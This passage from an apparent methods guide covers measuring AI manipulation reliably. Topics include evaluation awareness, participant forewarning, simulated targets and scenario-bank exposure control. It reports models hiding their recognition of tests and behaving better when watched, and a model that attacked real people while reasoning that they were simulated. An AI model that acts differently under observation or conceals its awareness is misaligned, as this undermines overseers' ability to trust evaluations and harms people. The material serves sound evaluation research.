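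| Older model | 108 of 400 (27%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1 point (−5.2 to 7.2) |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n conversations, the interval is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The unit is the conversation because replies within one conversation are not independent. For the new model, the square root is 0.0295, which gives a margin of 5.8 points.

The new model manipulates less when it sees the published names, as one would expect if it recognises them and behaves better as a result. But the substituted names might also prompt more hype. The older model's results make that explanation less likely, since it can't have learned the published names from the study and shows little difference. Subtracting its 1-point gap leaves 9 points, though this estimate is much less precise than the new model's gap alone, with an interval from 0.5 to 17.5.

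A difference near zero would not rule out that the new model recognises the test. The model might recognise the scenario from the $1,000 sum and the five-year horizon, which appear in both versions. Suspicion prompted by the general look of a test would also lower both rates, so it would not show up in the difference. A small effect is also easy to miss. With rates around 20%, it takes more than 1,300 conversations per version to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 3 percentage points.

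### Why a single awareness figure misleads

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on up to 37 open-weight models and found no single number that measures how test-aware a model is.

The researchers first had the models sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and real use. Of the 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format.

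In another experiment, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) could still tell the two contexts apart almost perfectly after rewording had made the model's own answers unreliable. The team also tested whether the framing of harmful requests changed how often 35 models complied.

These experiments do not seem to measure a single trait, because models that scored high on one did not reliably score high on the others. Of 15 correlations between six measures, only one was significant: models that were better at sorting transcripts were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues conclude that awareness has at least three weakly related parts, two of which are the internal signal and the ability to sort transcripts. They are less clear about the third, which they describe in one passage as how easily rewording disrupts the sorting and in another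 as sensitivity to framing.

The evidence for three separate abilities is weaker than the evidence against a single figure. Each correlation used only 32 to 36 models, so the study could easily have missed moderate links. For example, the correlation between the two sorting tasks was −0.18 across 32 models, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.2. That rules out the strong positive link a single trait would produce, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated. The models were also far smaller than today's frontier systems.

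For a manipulation test, an "awareness" figure means little unless the evaluator states how they measured it. The most important quantities are how easily the model recognises these scenarios and how much its tactic rate changes when it does. Adding a line that announces a test is an easy way to look for a change, but it needs a control. In the framing experiment, average compliance was 18% with the original wording, 13% when the prompt announced a grader and 12% when it stressed that the situation was real. An evaluator who had tried only the grader line might have attributed the whole drop to test awareness.

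### How often current models voice suspicion

The usual measure is the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. Rates vary widely by model and test. In *SayDo*'s hazardous tasks, models with visible reasoning voiced suspicion of being tested in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones in which they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of those episodes. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge.

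Donnelly and colleagues note that, in recent frontier system cards, the rate at which models say they are being tested has fallen between releases. This need not mean that the models have become less aware. The UK AI Security Institute found that spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

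Anthropic has also begun to report what it can read from a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure includes awareness that the model never voiced. According to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

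### Remedies and their limits

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by making its scenarios more realistic. The questions in EvalDetectBench can serve as a checklist: does the phrasing seem spontaneous, would a slightly wrong answer hurt anyone, and does the person already seem to know what a good answer looks like? For the finance scenario, the evaluator could replace the tidy choice between two funds with a rambling question about a pension that includes irrelevant worries and a change of mind. But a model with web access can look up a fictitious fund and find nothing, while a real fund would expose participants to slanted advice about a product they could buy.

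The evaluator should then measure recognition under the exact prompt and conversation length of the test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), models played assigned characters, and a character written to be wary of exploitation voiced the most suspicion. Suspicion also grew as more test questions arrived in the same conversation. These results are only suggestive because each character answered each question once, but they are a good reason to start a new conversation for every scenario. A recognition rate measured on an ordinary assistant also may not hold for a model playing MakeMePay's con artist.

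Another option is to build scenarios from real use. The evaluator takes a real conversation, deletes the assistant's last reply and has the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still contain traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. The identity of that model accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation looked, even after they had regenerated the last nine messages. The method also can't measure efficacy, because the real user never saw the new reply.

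Evaluators can also report results separately for runs in which the model says it suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others. The gap suggests that the overall rate understates the danger in real use, though it may also arise because the model was more suspicious in certain kinds of task. Comparing repeated runs of the same scenario would remove that problem.

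Evaluators should keep runs in which the model says it suspects a test, especially if it misbehaved. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better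 because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

The main weakness of splitting the results is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues showed this by training a model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. On one set of exam-style questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, but the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. The team then tried three families of methods for detecting this unstated recognition from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. Evaluators therefore can't yet rely on such methods to identify the runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

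Evaluators can at least estimate a range for how often a model manipulates when it doesn't recognise the test. Li and colleagues treat the rate of voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, and the rate when asked directly as an upper bound. Suppose a model uses manipulative tactics in 6% of all runs (an invented figure) and never does so when it recognises the test. If it recognises a share q of the runs, its rate in the remaining runs is 6% / (1 − q). Taking the rates for Opus 4.6 as an illustration, the lower bound (q = 2.3%) gives 6.1% and the upper bound (q = 45.5%) gives 11.0%. This range assumes that recognition is equally likely in every scenario and that the model answers honestly when asked. If it hides its awareness when asked, its rate in unrecognised runs could be above 11.0%.

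## Participants and simulated targets that know the method

The score on an efficacy test depends on what the target knows, and the target, like the model, can learn about the test in advance. Even if an evaluator keeps every scenario out of a model's training data, the score can be lower than last year's because some participants have taken part before or because the simulated target was trained on a description of the game.

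### Forewarning

Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how people respond when they know someone is about to try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 studies comparing participants who were warned before a persuasive message with participants who received only the message. The warned participants were less persuaded, by 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). The message still had some effect on them. In seven studies that included a group with neither warning nor message, the warned participants were 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group.

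Warning people only that someone would try to persuade them worked about as well as also telling them the topic and position of the message. In six experiments that varied how much people cared about the topic, the warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that affected them directly, such as a new exam at their own university, and by 0.01 on topics that did not. The effect also disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message, which suggests that people resist by preparing counterarguments.

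Most of these experiments were small and used fixed messages. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which a model talked with 3,208 Americans and argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. Knowing only that the chatbot has an agenda may therefore be enough to make participants harder to persuade, and they can learn that much more easily than the details of a scenario.

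Forewarning can also distort the first measurement. Wood and Quinn analysed a further 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message. The warned participants had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn attribute this shift to people wanting to avoid looking gullible later. Someone who recognises a manipulation study before giving a first rating may do the same, and the conversation will then appear to have changed their opinion less than it did.

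### Inoculation

Inoculation teaches people to recognise and resist a manipulative tactic, often by showing them a weakened example. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos that taught common tactics made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

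Judging a headline is quite different from resisting a chatbot, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on inoculation comes from static media. It cites five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people spot the tactic but did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded about accuracy.

The closest evidence from conversations comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the interface flagged manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective. A leak would probably have a weaker effect, because these participants got help during the conversation, about the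 message on the screen. The result gives a rough idea of how far a score could fall if participants knew the tactics well enough to name them as they appeared.

The two kinds of knowledge probably distort comparisons differently. A general warning should lower every model's score, so the ranking of models tested on the same pool may stay the same. Knowledge of a particular tactic should mostly hurt the models that use it. If people learn from press coverage about con artists who ask for only two or three dollars, a model that relies on small requests will do worse than one that does not, even if the two were equally effective before.

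### Participants who have seen it before

Most human studies recruit through crowdwork platforms, which pay people to complete surveys and experiments. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) showed that these workers are likely to take part in several related experiments. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 712,930 submissions in the records of 408 workers on the platform Prolific over a little more than three years, an average of about 1,750 per worker.

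Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart, in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015). The average effect fell by almost a quarter, from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. It fell most among people who switched to a different experimental condition the second time. Results can change even when people do not remember the first session. The researchers could not say why, and none of the tasks was a conversation with a persuasive model, so the figure is only a guide. In a manipulation study, the equivalent of switching conditions would be someone who first meets a model promoting the safe fund and later meets one promoting the risky fund, having already heard the case for the safe one.

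Whether this matters depends on how often an evaluator recruits from the same pool. Sehgal and colleagues report 53,504 active British workers on Prolific. The DeepMind study had 3,590 British participants, recruited through unnamed crowdwork platforms. Suppose an evaluator draws that many at random from Prolific each quarter and never excludes past participants. In the second round, about 7% of participants will have taken part before. If having taken part reduces the effect as much as Orchinik and Rand's warning did, the measured effect will drop by about 3%, which few studies could detect. After eight rounds, about 43% of participants will be returning, and an unchanged model will score about a fifth lower than in the first round. The real drop could be larger, because the busiest workers are the most likely to return, or smaller, because people forget and new workers join.

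### Participants who use AI

A participant may also use another AI during the study. If a chatbot drafts the participant's replies, the tested model is partly persuading another model. If the participant asks a chatbot whether a charity is real, one trained on the published study might reveal the deception.

Sehgal and colleagues linked the workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. They found AI assistance in 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Just 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions involved personal or subjective answers such as attitudes, and about half involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Researchers or the platform approved nearly all of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a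 payment decision and whose instructions explicitly banned AI. The histories covered only ChatGPT, so the true rate may be higher, but a rate near 1% would have little effect on an average.

In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that participants' use of AI ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking participants not to use AI and blocking pasted text reduced it but did not necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which suits a chat study because participants already have to type several messages. Checking the text alone will become less useful. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent, although the agents still left traces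 in how they behaved across a survey.

### How ethical safeguards expose the method

The charities, funds and supplements in the DeepMind study were fictitious, so no participant could act on slanted advice about a real one. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from checking whether the charities existed, though a participant could still look on a phone. At the end, the researchers disclosed the deception in a video and a text, then gave a compulsory quiz to make sure participants had understood.

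A good debrief therefore reveals the method to everyone who completes the study. They learn that the organisations were fictitious and the stakes were not what they seemed, and many return to the participant pool. This affects the behavioural measures as well as the beliefs. A returning participant may see no point in donating to an invented charity, or may donate freely because they believe no money will change hands. Card readers can know this too, so comparing the chat group with them removes some of the error but not necessarily all of it.

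Researchers should still debrief participants. Participants hear a one-sided case from a model that may have instructions to manipulate them, and some of the effect can last for months. Skipping the debrief would keep the participant pool unaware of the method but could leave them misled. The debrief should correct every false statement and explain that the model was arguing for an assigned side, but it does not have to reproduce the system prompt.

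### Ways to keep human scores comparable

The easiest protection is an exclusion list of account numbers from earlier studies. Asking people whether they have taken part before is a poor substitute. *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes the 2015 researchers' warning that self-reports miss some repeat participants, including some whose behaviour has changed a great deal. A list should cover every study that used the same deception. Evaluators who share a platform could pool their lists, but account numbers do not carry over to other platforms. Exclusion also shrinks the pool of available participants. Four rounds a year at the size of the British DeepMind sample would use up more than a quarter of Prolific's active British workers, so it makes sense to exclude only people from closely related studies.

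A new cover story helps with people the list misses. In the DeepMind finance experiments, participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. If the next study uses the same invitation, renaming the funds will do little to disguise it. But a new story may make the test easier or harder, as the unusually convincing focus-group reviews in the health experiments showed. The evaluator should run the old and new stories side by side on fresh participants before comparing scores between them.

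Some participants will still see through the study, and evaluators can ask about this after the final measurements and before the debrief. They should first ask an open question about the study's purpose, because asking directly whether the charity seemed real encourages people to say they had doubts all along. The main result should include suspicious participants, because a clumsy manipulator itself arouses suspicion, and removing the people it failed to fool would improve its score. Evaluators should also report a separate result for unsuspicious participants.

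Evaluators can also recruit people who have taken part in few studies. Prolific has let researchers filter for them since 2016, for example by admitting only those with fewer than ten previous studies (Damer, 2016, *New prescreening filter*). Beginners may respond differently from experienced workers, so evaluators who switch need an overlapping round in which both groups talk to the same model. They also need one when they move to a new platform, where participants may use AI much more often.

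The most durable solution is a design that needs no deception. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment asked participants which of two real non-profits with opposing aims should receive a $100 donation, and Hackenburg and colleagues used donations to Save the Children. An evaluator could go further and tell everyone at the start that the model will argue for one side. A leak then matters much less, because participants who have read about the study know little that the others haven't been told. However, this openness makes the effect smaller. If it halves the effect, detecting it with the same confidence takes about four times as many participants. The score also no longer represents an unsuspecting user, the case that worries people most about manipulation. An open study is therefore better suited to tracking models over the years than to estimating the harm from covert influence.

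A deceptive study can gain some of this stability by warning a randomly chosen part of the sample. If the warning used to cut persuasion by 48% and now cuts it by much less, many of the supposedly naive participants probably already know the method. In the earlier example, with 43% of the sample returning, the measured cut would shrink to about 35%. That difference would be hard to establish, since Orchinik and Rand's estimate had a margin of error of about 11 points with 3,208 participants. The comparison would detect widespread awareness in the participant pool, but not a gradual increase.

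### Simulated targets

Simulated targets need no debrief and do not remember the last game. An evaluator can also keep the same target unchanged for years, so that a difference in scores comes from the tested models. MakeMePay does this by using GPT-4o as the target. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) also gave each target the same opening message and initial level of agreement, whichever model was trying to persuade it.

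Their results show why the target has to stay the same. Models tried to persuade each other of 961 debatable claims and 817 false ones, and the target rated its agreement on a five-point scale as the conversation went on. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama-3.3-70B, but comparatively flexible on debatable ones. An evaluator who swaps one target model for the other cannot correct the scores with a constant, because the size of the change depends on the scenarios.

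Developers can practise against a fixed target, deliberately or by training on published transcripts. The main danger is that the tested model may learn what works on that target and on nobody else. The courtroom models trained by Wei and colleagues came close to the maximum score against the juror they had practised on. A newer target avoids familiar weaknesses, but the main danger then is that it recognises the test, because its training data may include MakeMePay's public code. It could refuse to pay the con artist, which would make the tested model look safer, or play along because it treats payment as the expected ending.

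Neither kind of target behaves quite like a person. In the DeepMind study, which allows a direct comparison for propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had language models play participants with high or low expertise and high or low resistance, then counted manipulative tactics with the same kind of automated judge.

| Instructions to the tested model | Responses with a tactic, human participants | Responses with a tactic, simulated participants |
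|---|---|---|
| Covert goal and a list of tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The rates were two to two and a half times as high with simulated participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think that the two groups behaved differently in conversation. But the researchers could also prompt the tested model more aggressively when no person would see the output, so the difference in participants may not explain the whole gap. The same condition had the higher rate in both groups, and the ratio between the two conditions was roughly the same. This suggests that simulated targets are more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model would manipulate people.

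Bozdag and colleagues report that their efficacy results agree with human judgements of persuasiveness, including those from earlier studies. This agreement is encouraging for rankings, but it covers only models from 2023 and 2024 and does not show that a tactic learned by training against a simulated target would work on a person.

### Rotating targets and checking them against people

Evaluators can combine old and new targets so that the weaknesses of one do not decide the result.

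1. Keep at least three targets from different developers. At least one should be an open-weight model, so that no company can withdraw it. Keep the identity and instructions of another secret.
2. Before adding a target, ask it about the game in a fresh conversation with web access off. Then have it play the published version and a disguised version with different roles and amounts. If it resists far more in the published version and the older targets do not, it probably knows the game.
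3. Give every target the same opening message and starting position for a given scenario. Run a few older tested models against both the outgoing and the incoming target before retiring the outgoing one.
4. Report the score against each target separately. An average can hide a gain that appears against only one of them.
5. Whenever a target changes, and before any release decision that depends on the scores, run a random sample of scenarios with human participants. Use at least two tested models, so that the results show whether people and simulated targets agree about the difference between them.

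The fourth step might produce results like these.

| Invented data: share of games won | Older model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A, public for two years | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Target B, never disclosed | 28% | 33% | 5 points |
| Target C, added this year | 24% | 30% | 6 points |

Most of the gain against target A is probably specific to that target, but target A might instead be unusually sensitive to a real improvement. The human sample helps to decide between these explanations. If success rates with people are around 50%, about 770 participants per model give a margin of error of 5 percentage points on the difference between models. That is enough to distinguish a 25-point gain from a 5-point gain, but not to establish that a 5-point gain is real.

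When measuring propensity, the evaluator should also compare each model's tactic rates with simulated targets and with people, under the same prompt. Suppose the rate with simulated targets is usually about twice the rate with people, but for one new model it is only half. That model may have recognised the simulated targets and behaved better with them, so the evaluator should rely on the human conversations until it can explain the difference from the transcripts.

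## Building a scenario bank and limiting how often each scenario is used

When participants or simulated targets know too much, an evaluator can recruit new people or add another target. Scenarios are harder to replace, because each one must be written, piloted and given a scoring rule that works. Exam boards face the same problem with questions, so they keep a large bank, draw each exam from it and limit how often any question appears. Their methods are a good starting point, but they rest on an assumption about leaks that is wrong for AI models.

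### Why adaptive exams overuse their best questions

A computerised adaptive exam chooses each question in light of the candidate's earlier answers. After every answer, the program updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and looks for the question that will sharpen the estimate most. The usual measure of this is Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model of item response theory is

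I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the candidate's chance of success. Information peaks when P is one half. At that point, a question with a = 2 has an information of 1 and a question with a = 1 has 0.25, so one answer to the sharper question is worth four answers to the other. A program that always takes the most informative question will keep returning to a small group of highly discriminating ones.

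*Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) reports a simulation of 7,000 adaptive maths tests, each with 20 questions from a bank of 360. With no limit on how often a question could be used, the most popular question appeared in every test, while 61% of the bank, about 220 questions, never appeared. An exam board would have paid for those questions without using them, and candidates could have prepared by memorising a few dozen of the others.

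The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes how some AI evaluators now test adaptively because it takes fewer questions. An evaluator who picks scenarios by hand can also end up reusing the handful that best separated the last few models.

### Methods of exposure control

The most common remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, which separates selecting a question from administering it. In a manipulation test, let P(S) be the probability that the program selects a scenario, and let r be the highest exposure rate the evaluator will accept. If P(S) is no higher than r, the program administers the scenario every time it selects it. If P(S) exceeds r, the program administers the scenario with probability r / P(S), and otherwise sets it aside and moves on to the next best. For example, if the program selects a scenario for 60% of forms and the cap is 20%, it administers the scenario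 one third of the times it is selected, so the scenario appears in 60% × 1/3 = 20% of forms.

But setting one scenario aside makes the program select others more often, which changes their P(S). The exam board therefore has to simulate thousands of tests, adjust the probabilities and simulate again. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp, 2009) cites an estimate that 10 to 12 rounds may be enough, and notes that any change to the bank means repeating the process. Even then the cap holds only approximately. In *S2A3* (2026), Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues applied a variant of the method to 100,000 simulated sessions of the Duolingo English Test. They set a cap of 1%, far below the roughly 20% common in high-stakes exams, and the most-used questions reached 1.09% to 1.24%. The method may also do little to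 increase the use of neglected questions, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024).

An overall cap can hide heavy use among similar candidates. A very hard question might appear in only 5% of tests and still reach almost every strong candidate. Lewis and Stocking (1995), in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore control exposure separately at each level of ability. Separate limits would matter for AI because the leading models probably have similar, high ability levels and would all draw the same hard scenarios. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe a comparison of five methods in which this one had the lowest overlap between tests but lost some precision, particularly for the weakest candidates and the strongest, which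 would include the leading models.

*Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006) describes another approach, in which the exam board sorts the questions by discrimination and divides them into layers. Each test starts with the least discriminating layer, while the estimate of ability is still rough, and ends with the most discriminating. Within a layer, the program picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate.

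Discriminating questions are often harder, so the layers can differ in difficulty. To prevent this, the exam board can first group questions of similar difficulty and then put one from each group into each layer. In simulations where difficulty and discrimination were correlated, this made exposure 74% less uneven and slightly improved accuracy. *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019) explains that a test may still not include enough of the most discriminating questions in its later stages, which lowers precision. Taking more questions from the upper layers helps with this.

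van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, avoid the advance simulations by deciding before each test which questions are eligible for that candidate. The program makes a random draw for every question and adds a constraint that rules out the ones that fail. After each test it updates the probabilities. In a simplified version, the new probability is the old one multiplied by r and divided by the question's exposure rate so far, up to a maximum of 1. If a question has been eligible half the time, has appeared in 40% of tests and has a cap of 20%, its probability of eligibility falls from 50% to 25%.

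They tried this on a bank from the Law School Admission Test with a cap of 25%. Without control, 38 questions and reading passages exceeded the cap, and their average exposure was 70%. With control, none exceeded it by as much as one percentage point, and the loss of precision was negligible. An exam board can also remove a compromised question or add a new one without recalculating, because the probabilities adjust automatically. Van der Linden and Choi later made them adjust faster (*Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, 2020).

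With a large bank, the choice between these ways of enforcing a cap makes little difference to precision. Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp compared three of them on banks of 500 questions, and measurement error differed only in the third decimal place. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) reports that, across 15 instruments, the rule for selecting questions affected accuracy far less than it affected exposure. However, *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off, in which tighter exposure control reduced precision.

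### How much two forms overlap

Chen and colleagues also report results from a simulation by Chang (1998) that compared several methods on 30-question tests. Overlap is the share of questions two tests have in common.

| Method | Average overlap, bank of 360 | Highest overlap between any two tests, bank of 360 | Average overlap, bank of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 37% | 100% | 34% |
| Some randomness in the first few questions | 36% | 100% | 34% |
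| Sympson-Hetter | 10.4% | 60% | 10.3% |
| Stocking and Lewis, conditional on ability | 8.9% | 33% | 5.9% |
| Purely random selection (calculated) | 8.3% | – | 4.2% |

Doubling the bank barely helped when nothing controlled exposure, because the program kept choosing the same questions. It also didn't help under the Sympson-Hetter method, which capped each question's use at 10% of tests in that simulation. At that rate, 300 questions are enough to fill every 30-question test, so the program could make little use of the other 420. An evaluator who builds a larger bank should also lower the cap, or the new scenarios may go unused.

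Suppose an evaluator draws two random forms of 30 scenarios each from a bank of 300. Each scenario in the second form has a 10% chance of being in the first, so the forms share three scenarios on average. The chance that they share none is only about 4%. In general, the expected fraction of a form that overlaps with another of the same length is the form's length divided by the size of the bank.

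When some scenarios appear more often than others, overlap rises. Chen and colleagues show that for a large number of tests it is approximately

overlap = m + v / m

where m is the average exposure rate and v is the variance of the exposure rates. In Chang's uncontrolled test with 360 questions, m was 0.083 and v was 0.024, which gives 0.37. The average rate is fixed by the length of the test and the size of the bank, so a selection method can reduce overlap only by evening out the rates.

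### One logged run can expose a scenario to every later model

All these methods assume that candidates remember a few questions and pass them on to a few people. On that assumption, a question that appears in 20% of exams is much safer than one that appears in 60%. But when an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer may keep the whole scenario word for word and train every later model on it. A scenario used in one test may then be as compromised as one used in fifty.

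The overlap between two forms understates how many scenarios a developer has already received. If each form is 30 scenarios drawn at random from a bank of 300, two forms will share 3 scenarios on average. But for a developer who has already received five forms, the chance that a given scenario was in none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 12 of the 30 scenarios in the sixth form will already be in the developer's logs.

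The same problem affects exposure rates that count models as if they were unrelated people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average exposure rates below 12% for adaptive tests of language models, which would be reassuringly low for a human exam. But if 12 out of 100 models have received a scenario and those 12 come from six developers, all six developers may have a copy of it.

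There are also practical reasons to avoid adaptive selection. Van der Linden and Veldkamp found their method stable after 1,000 candidates, far more than the number of models any evaluator will test. Choosing the most discriminating scenarios also requires better estimates of discrimination than evaluators can get from so few models. It makes more sense to use a simpler scheme that chooses scenarios at random within categories and uses each one only once with each developer.

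Exam boards use a similar method, dividing a large bank of questions into smaller ones and rotating them. *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates* notes that rotation can substantially improve control over how often each question is used, with little loss of accuracy. Unlike an exam board, an evaluator can't reuse an old set of scenarios with the same developer.

### Exposure budgets

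A bank of 240 scenarios is enough for six tests with one developer if each test uses 40 scenarios and none are reused. If that developer releases a model every two months, the scenarios run out after a year. The same 240 scenarios can also supply six tests for a second developer, as long as no information about them passes between the two companies. A scenario that leaks publicly can no longer be used with any developer.

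The evaluator should also count exposure by channel, meaning the route by which a scenario reaches someone. If the evaluator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer receives nothing and the scenario can be reused. An ordinary commercial connection should count as full exposure. A connection under an agreement not to keep the data falls in between, and how far to trust it depends on the technical protections around the test. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest lower caps for exam sites where leaks are more likely. Similarly, an evaluator might allow one use through an ordinary connection and two under such an agreement, and set no fixed limit for tests on its own machines.

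Running a test can also reveal scenarios to the companies that host the simulated target and the judge. MakeMePay and the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval both use GPT-4o as the simulated target, so if GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, testing another company's model with either of them also sends the scenarios to OpenAI. A judge hosted by a third company adds a third set of logs. Suppose an evaluator tests three developers in each round, gives each of them 40 different new scenarios and uses a target hosted by one of them. That developer receives 120 new scenarios per round, so it sees the whole bank of 240 in two rounds instead of six. The evaluator can avoid this by running the target and the judge on its own machines. If that isn't possible, giving all three developers the same 40 scenarios means the host receives only 40 per round, and it also makes the three scores easier to compare.

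Using each scenario only once makes comparisons between models less precise. Suppose a model's success rate varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the evaluator tests two equally capable models on different random forms of 40 scenarios, the choice of scenarios alone will produce a difference of up to about 9 points in 95% of cases, however many conversations the evaluator runs per scenario. Matching the forms on difficulty reduces this error, which is a good reason to estimate each scenario's difficulty before using the bank.

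### Writing the scenarios

The evaluator should start from a grid, so that every form covers the same content. The grid needs both domain and country, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed by both. The eight tactics they counted fit into five groups: emotional appeals (guilt and fear), hostility to an out-group, sowing doubt, false promises, and pressure (to conform or to hurry).

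The grid classifies each scenario by the tactic it gives the tested model an opening to use, because the model chooses which tactic, if any, it uses. For example, a target who mentions a deadline gives the model an opening for false urgency. The type of target matters too, because a model may succeed with a newcomer to investing and fail with an experienced investor.

These categories multiply quickly. The following grid would suit a bank of 240.

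| Feature | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Finance, health, public policy, personal relationships | 4 |
| Tactic | The five groups above | 5 |
| Target | Inexperienced, experienced | 2 |
| Country | United States, United Kingdom, India | 3 |

Four domains, five tactics and two targets give 40 combinations. Each form contains one scenario for each combination, with the countries spread as evenly as possible. Across six forms, every combination appears twice for each country. Using all eight tactics separately would raise the number of combinations to 64, so the evaluator would need longer forms or forms that omit some combinations.

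A grid of this size supports an overall score, but not a separate score for each combination. Even a whole domain has only ten scenarios per form, so its success rate would have a margin of error of at least 12 points if scenarios vary as much as before. An evaluator who needs reliable results for health should write more health scenarios and accept fewer tests or less coverage elsewhere.

Scenarios in a bank also need to differ in substance. If five scenarios all involve a landlord withholding a deposit, a developer who has seen one has learned something about the other four. The evaluator should give such scenarios a common family label and avoid spreading a family across several tests of the same developer. Van der Linden and Veldkamp make a similar recommendation for exams, which is to control how often a reading passage appears when several questions refer to it. To make the scenarios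 more varied, the evaluator can also have several writers work separately from different sources and limit how many scenarios come from any one generator.

### Pilot runs

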